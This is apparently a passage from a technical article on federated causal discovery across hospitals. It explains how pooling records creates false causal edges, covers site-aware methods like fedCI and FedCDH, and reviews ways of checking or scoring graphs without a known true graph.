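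The PC algorithm keeps a line if its test statistic is above 2.58. With 50 patients per hospital, the expected statistic is 5.4, so the pooled graph gains a line between X and Z that is in neither hospital's graph. Under Filter and colleagues' scheme, both hospitals' correct graphs then differ from the pooled one on X's effect on Z and Z's effect on X, and both get the lowest graph score, −1. A clinic chain with branches in both places would get the same wrong graph as the coordinator and score 0, the best possible.

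The rewards leave both hospitals worse off. If the empty coalition has the value of the worst party, −1, each hospital's Shapley value is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Because these values are equal, both hospitals receive the pooled graph. Each therefore replaces a correct graph with a wrong one, although the scheme's measure counts this as a gain.

Pooling can also hide a real effect. Suppose X and Z have a correlation of 0.5 within each hospital because X affects Z, and the hospitals' averages of (X, Z) are (0, 0) and (2, −1). The difference between the averages adds −0.5 to the pooled covariance, which cancels the covariance produced by the real effect, so the pooled graph loses a line that is in both hospitals' graphs.

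### An error that grows with the data

More records reduce sampling error but make this error more certain. The table compares the two errors for two hospitals of equal size. In the middle column, the hospitals have the same averages, and X and Z have a real correlation of 0.05. In the right-hand column, X and Z are unrelated within each hospital, but both averages are half a unit higher at one of them, which gives a pooled correlation of 0.06.

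| Records per hospital | Chance of missing the real line | Chance of adding the false line |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 93% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 52% |
| 4,000 | 3% | over 99% |

Kang and colleagues build confidence regions by repeating the PC algorithm with noisy tests. These regions would not help here, because with enough records, almost every repetition would still produce a graph with the false line.

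A pooled slope far from the hospitals' own slopes is a warning sign, though. In the first example, with 1,000 patients each, both hospitals would usually estimate a slope of Z on X within about 0.06 of zero, while the pooled slope is 0.5. If the hospitals differed only by chance, the pooled slope would be close to the average of their own slopes.

If one hospital prescribes a drug by age and another ignores age, the arrow age → drug belongs only in the first hospital's graph. *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference* notes that no single graph is then right for every party. A hospital judged against a shared graph can get a low score because its own graph is correct for its patients.

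### Adding a column for the hospital

Federated causal discovery learns a causal graph from records that stay with the parties. Many of its methods assume that all parties share one causal model. *Federated Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous Data* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2024) compares seven earlier methods and lists five that require every party's data to have the same distribution.

One way to handle differences is to treat the hospital as a variable and compare only patients of the same hospital. Hahn, Zajak and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding*, do this with a test called fedCI. To check whether X and Z are independent, it fits two models:

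- Z = the hospital's own level + noise
- Z = the hospital's own level + b · X + noise

The test statistic is twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, which measure how well the models fit. At the 1% level, the algorithm keeps the line if the statistic is above 6.63. Suppose each of the two hospitals has 50 patients. Without hospital levels in the models, adding X cuts the error variance from 2 to 1.5, and the statistic is about 100 · ln(2/1.5) = 29. With the levels, the error variance is 1 in both models, the statistic is about 1 on average, and the algorithm usually removes the false line.

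The hospitals can do this without pooling their records. In one version of the method, each hospital works out its own level. For a straight line, this amounts to subtracting the hospital's own averages from its data and sending the server two sums, Σx² and Σxz, which here are about 50 and 0 for each hospital. The server adds the sums across hospitals and gets b ≈ 0/100 = 0. Secure aggregation hides each hospital's sums from the server. A hospital that doesn't measure one of the variables sends masked zeros, so the server can't tell which hospitals measured what.

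Adding up evidence this way also finds connections that separate tests miss. In one example with two sites, the sites' own tests gave p-values of 0.092 and 0.325. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, gave 0.135, which suggests independence. fedCI gave 0.034 and correctly found the connection at the 5% level.

Hahn and colleagues ran 10,800 simulations based on 30 graphs with five variables and measured how far the learned graphs were from the correct ones, where 1 is the largest possible distance. With 12 sites, they found:

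| Total records | Pooled records with a site column | fedCI | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.344 | 0.341 | 0.403 |
| 5,000 | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.208 |

Keeping the records apart therefore barely reduced accuracy. The experiment did not include pooled records without a site column, so it does not show how much the column helps. The distances also look better than they should, because each method could return several graphs and the researchers counted only the closest match.

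Hospital levels correct for different averages but not for different effects. If X raises Z by 0.5 at one hospital and lowers it by 0.5 at the other, the common slope b is zero and the test misses the effect at both hospitals. The levels can also remove real evidence. If one hospital gives every patient a drug and the other gives it to none, the test cannot separate the drug's effect from the difference between the hospitals.

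### When differences between hospitals help

FedCDH, the method of Li, Ng and colleagues, also adds a site variable, but its test can detect any kind of dependence. It uses the differences between sites to find the direction of the arrows. Suppose a protein X and a disease score Y are connected, and the local diet makes X two units higher on average at one hospital. If X raises Y by 0.8 per unit, the average of Y is 1.6 higher there too. If Y affects X instead, the average of Y is the same at both hospitals. The diet acts as a natural experiment, provided it affects Y only through X.

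Neither hospital could have found this direction alone, so if finding it is worth 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Two hospitals with the same diet would not have found it even together. The same differences that produce false lines when the coordinator ignores them can therefore make a party's data valuable.

*Regret-Based Federated Causal Discovery with Unknown Interventions* (Baldo and Assaad, 2025) applies the same idea to hospital policies that the coordinator doesn't know about. The algorithm finds the CPDAG that all the parties share, then directs more of its edges from how the policies change the structure at different sites.

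A third approach avoids the site variable. *Horizontal and Vertical Federated Causal Structure Learning via Higher-order Cumulants*, by Chen, Gu and colleagues, assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise. Each party sends cumulants, statistics that describe the shape of a distribution, such as how lopsided it is. If X causes Y and they have no common cause, a certain combination of these cumulants is zero in the true direction but not in the reverse one. The server averages the parties' cumulants, weighted by number of records. Each party measures its cumulants around its own averages, so a shift like the one in the mountains does no harm. But if X's effect on Y is 0.2 at one hospital and 0.8 at the other, the combination in the true direction is proportional to the average of the squared effects minus the square of the average effect, 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09. Because this is not zero, the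 method can miss the direction.

On the protein data from Sachs and co-authors, this method had an F1 score of 0.60 for finding lines and 0.30 for arrows, against 0.50 and 0.22 for FedCDH. The comparison put FedCDH at a disadvantage, because the researchers gave random directions to any lines it left undirected. Still, a reference that gets so many arrows wrong is a weak basis for payments.

A coordinator could still replace the plain pooled graph with one that accounts for the sites. In the mountain example, both hospitals would then score 0 instead of −1. No one has yet tried scoring coalitions this way, and it would not remove errors that all the hospitals share, such as failing to record age.

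### Checks that do not need the true graph

Few true graphs are known, so researchers have developed ways to check a graph without knowing the true one. To work as a utility function, such a check would have to give each coalition a number that rises as its graph gets closer to the truth. It should also give a low score to a tiny hospital that finds no connections. The papers below use their checks to reject graphs or choose between them. No one has yet used any of these checks to score the parties who supplied the data, so we can only reason about how well they would work as utility functions.

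#### Do graphs of different variables agree?

Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Compatibility*, run the same algorithm on different subsets of the variables and check whether the resulting graphs could all come from one causal model. In the earlier example, exercise reduces weight directly but also raises appetite. If the two effects on weight cancel exactly, the PC algorithm concludes from exercise, appetite and weight that weight affects appetite. If exercise is replaced with thyroid activity, which affects weight but not appetite, the algorithm concludes that appetite affects weight. These conclusions cannot both be true, so at least one of the algorithm's assumptions is wrong. Testing the graph on held-out patients would not reveal this, because exercise and weight are uncorrelated in the whole population.

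Faller and colleagues found that the amount of disagreement correlates with the number of wrong edges. They point out that this check tests the algorithm on the data, not a particular graph, so the full graph can be right even when the smaller ones disagree.

The check would miss the mountain error. If thin air raises three otherwise unrelated variables, the algorithm connects all three, and it connects each pair when run on two variables at a time, so the graphs agree perfectly even though all of them are wrong. A hospital with 30 records also gets a perfect score if its data show no connections in any subset of variables, so the check would need a separate reward for the connections a coalition finds.

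#### Is the graph better than random?

In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) count how many of a graph's implied independences the data contradict, then shuffle the variables' names on the graph many times, counting again each time. The p-value is the share of shuffled graphs with no more contradictions than the original. They report that beating random graphs is surprisingly hard, and that graphs from experts and algorithms often fail to do so.

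The test has little power when shuffling the names often gives an equivalent graph. For the collider X → Y ← Z, two of the six ways to assign the names give the same graph, so the p-value is 1/3 even if the graph is exactly right. Users can spot this problem from a second number, the share of shuffled graphs that are equivalent to the original. A graph with no edges, or with every possible edge, always has a p-value of 1.

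This at least keeps a hospital that finds nothing from getting a good score. But equivalent graphs get the same result, so a party could get no credit for finding the direction of an edge. The coordinator must also choose which data to use for the test. If it uses the pooled records without a site column, the thin air will make correct graphs look wrong again.

#### Can the graph explain an unusual event?

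Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, start from the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. They score an outlier by −ln(p), where p is the probability of a value at least as extreme. Suppose an accident disturbs a system, and one variable reaches a level seen 1 time in 10 while another reaches a level seen 1 time in 1,000. The scores are 2.3 and 6.9. If the graph has the first variable as the only cause of the second, the jump of 4.6 has a probability of at most about e^(−4.6), or 1%. When the test looks for the largest jump among L variables, the p-value is

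1 − (1 − e^(−jump))^L

which is 4.9% for five variables, just enough to reject the graph at the 5% level.

One event can be enough, but users must know where the disturbance started, or at least how many variables it hit directly. This simple version also assumes that at most one path connects any two variables. It can detect when a graph reverses the disturbance's path or cuts it off, but not mistakes in parts of the system that the event never reached.

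In tests on a cloud-computing application, the new method often rejected a widely used graph of how the services depend on each other, especially under heavy traffic. The same graph had done better than random ones in the shuffling test, but a graph can do that and still be wrong. On measurements from the Causal Chambers, where the graph is probably accurate, the method rejected it no more often than expected by chance.

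A stricter version of the test, which predicts each variable from its causes, could detect the mountain error. Suppose an illness raises X to 8 in one patient at the lowland hospital. A straight line fitted to the pooled records predicts a Z of 4.5, but the patient's Z stays near 0, 3.7 standard deviations below the prediction.

The p-values would be a poor basis for payments, however. If a graph is correct, its p-value in this version is a random number between 0 and 1, so two hospitals with the same correct graph but different events could earn very different amounts. A network could use the test to reject a reference graph before anyone is paid, but not to rank the hospitals.

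#### Asking a model about each arrow

*CausalGrade* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model called Jev, which gives probabilities for the answers to yes/no questions. Jev receives a statistical report on the data, together with predictions from a model trained on simulated causal systems, and estimates the probability Q that each possible arrow exists. A graph's score is the sum of Q for every arrow it contains and 1 − Q for every possible arrow it leaves out. If Q is 0.6 for X → Z and 0.3 for Z → X, the graph X → Z scores 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, the graph without an arrow scores 1.1, and the graph Z → X scores 0.7.

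The method picked the best of five graphs in 54.4% of 500 simulated tasks, compared with 48.4% for self-compatibility. On the protein data, it succeeded in 66.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 63.5% for self-compatibility. Those 200 tasks were repeated samples from one dataset with one reference graph, so they provide little evidence about other systems.

CausalGrade comes closest to a ready-made utility function, because it gives any graph a number on a fixed scale. But adding an arrow whose Q is below 0.5 lowers the score, so a coalition with weak evidence could score well by reporting an empty graph. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the score favors graphs with few arrows. Their five candidate graphs had different numbers of arrows, so some of CausalGrade's success may come from choosing the sparser graph. If the report describes the pooled records, it will also include the false correlation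 between X and Z.

#### Predicting a held-out experiment

The most direct check is to predict the result of an experiment that nobody used to learn the graph. Suppose doctors raise X by one unit in 50 randomly chosen patients and leave another 50 alone. Each hospital's own graph predicts no change in Z. If the coordinator reads the pooled line as X → Z, the pooled graph predicts a rise of 0.5. The standard error of the measured difference is 0.2, so the result would usually be closer to the hospitals' prediction than to the pooled graph's.

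A coalition's utility could be minus the squared error of its prediction. Measured against the true effect, each hospital alone would score 0, and so would the empty coalition if it predicts no effect. Both hospitals together would score −0.25, which gives each a Shapley value of −0.125. These values would be negative even though both hospitals' records are sound, because the error comes from how the coordinator combined them. If the pooled data included a site column, every coalition would score 0.

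An experiment tests only the effects of the variables it changes. It also represents only the patients who took part, and the hospital that ran it would hold the results used to judge the other hospitals. Still, a trial of one drug would be far cheaper than learning a graph of 20 variables by experiment.

In their review of earlier work, Orchard and colleagues describe a method that needs no experiment. It predicts the relationship between variables that were left out when learning the graph. However, equivalent graphs, such as a chain and its reverse, can lead to the same prediction.

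### Agreeing on the assumptions first

Each of these checks depends on assumptions that the parties may be unable to test. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, argue that the field has no shared rules for choosing between such assumptions. Researchers prefer some by habit, and benchmarks implicitly favour others through the graphs, noise and sample sizes their designers choose.

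In one of their experiments, with 50 variables and 1,000 records, the FLOP algorithm beat DirectLiNGAM on random graphs, although the data met all of DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. DirectLiNGAM did better on chains without colliders. A network that chose its algorithm using a benchmark of random graphs could therefore end up with the worse one for its own question. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) also found in *OCDB* that current algorithms perform unevenly across different kinds of real data.

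Kugler and colleagues want researchers to state when their assumptions fail and to design benchmarks that deliberately violate them. Hospitals could do the same before sharing any data by simulating sites with different patients and checking which sites the scoring rule would reward.

The hospitals would also have to agree on what counts as a connection. In one example by Kugler and colleagues, X₁ affects X₂ and X₃, and each one-unit rise in X₂ lowers X₃ by one unit. The effects cancel, so X₂ and X₃ have zero correlation, but they are still dependent because the noise is not Gaussian. An algorithm that tests correlations would delete the line between them however many records the hospitals pooled. One that tests for any kind of dependence would find the line with enough records. A hospital whose data reveal the line would lose points under the first algorithm and gain them under the second.
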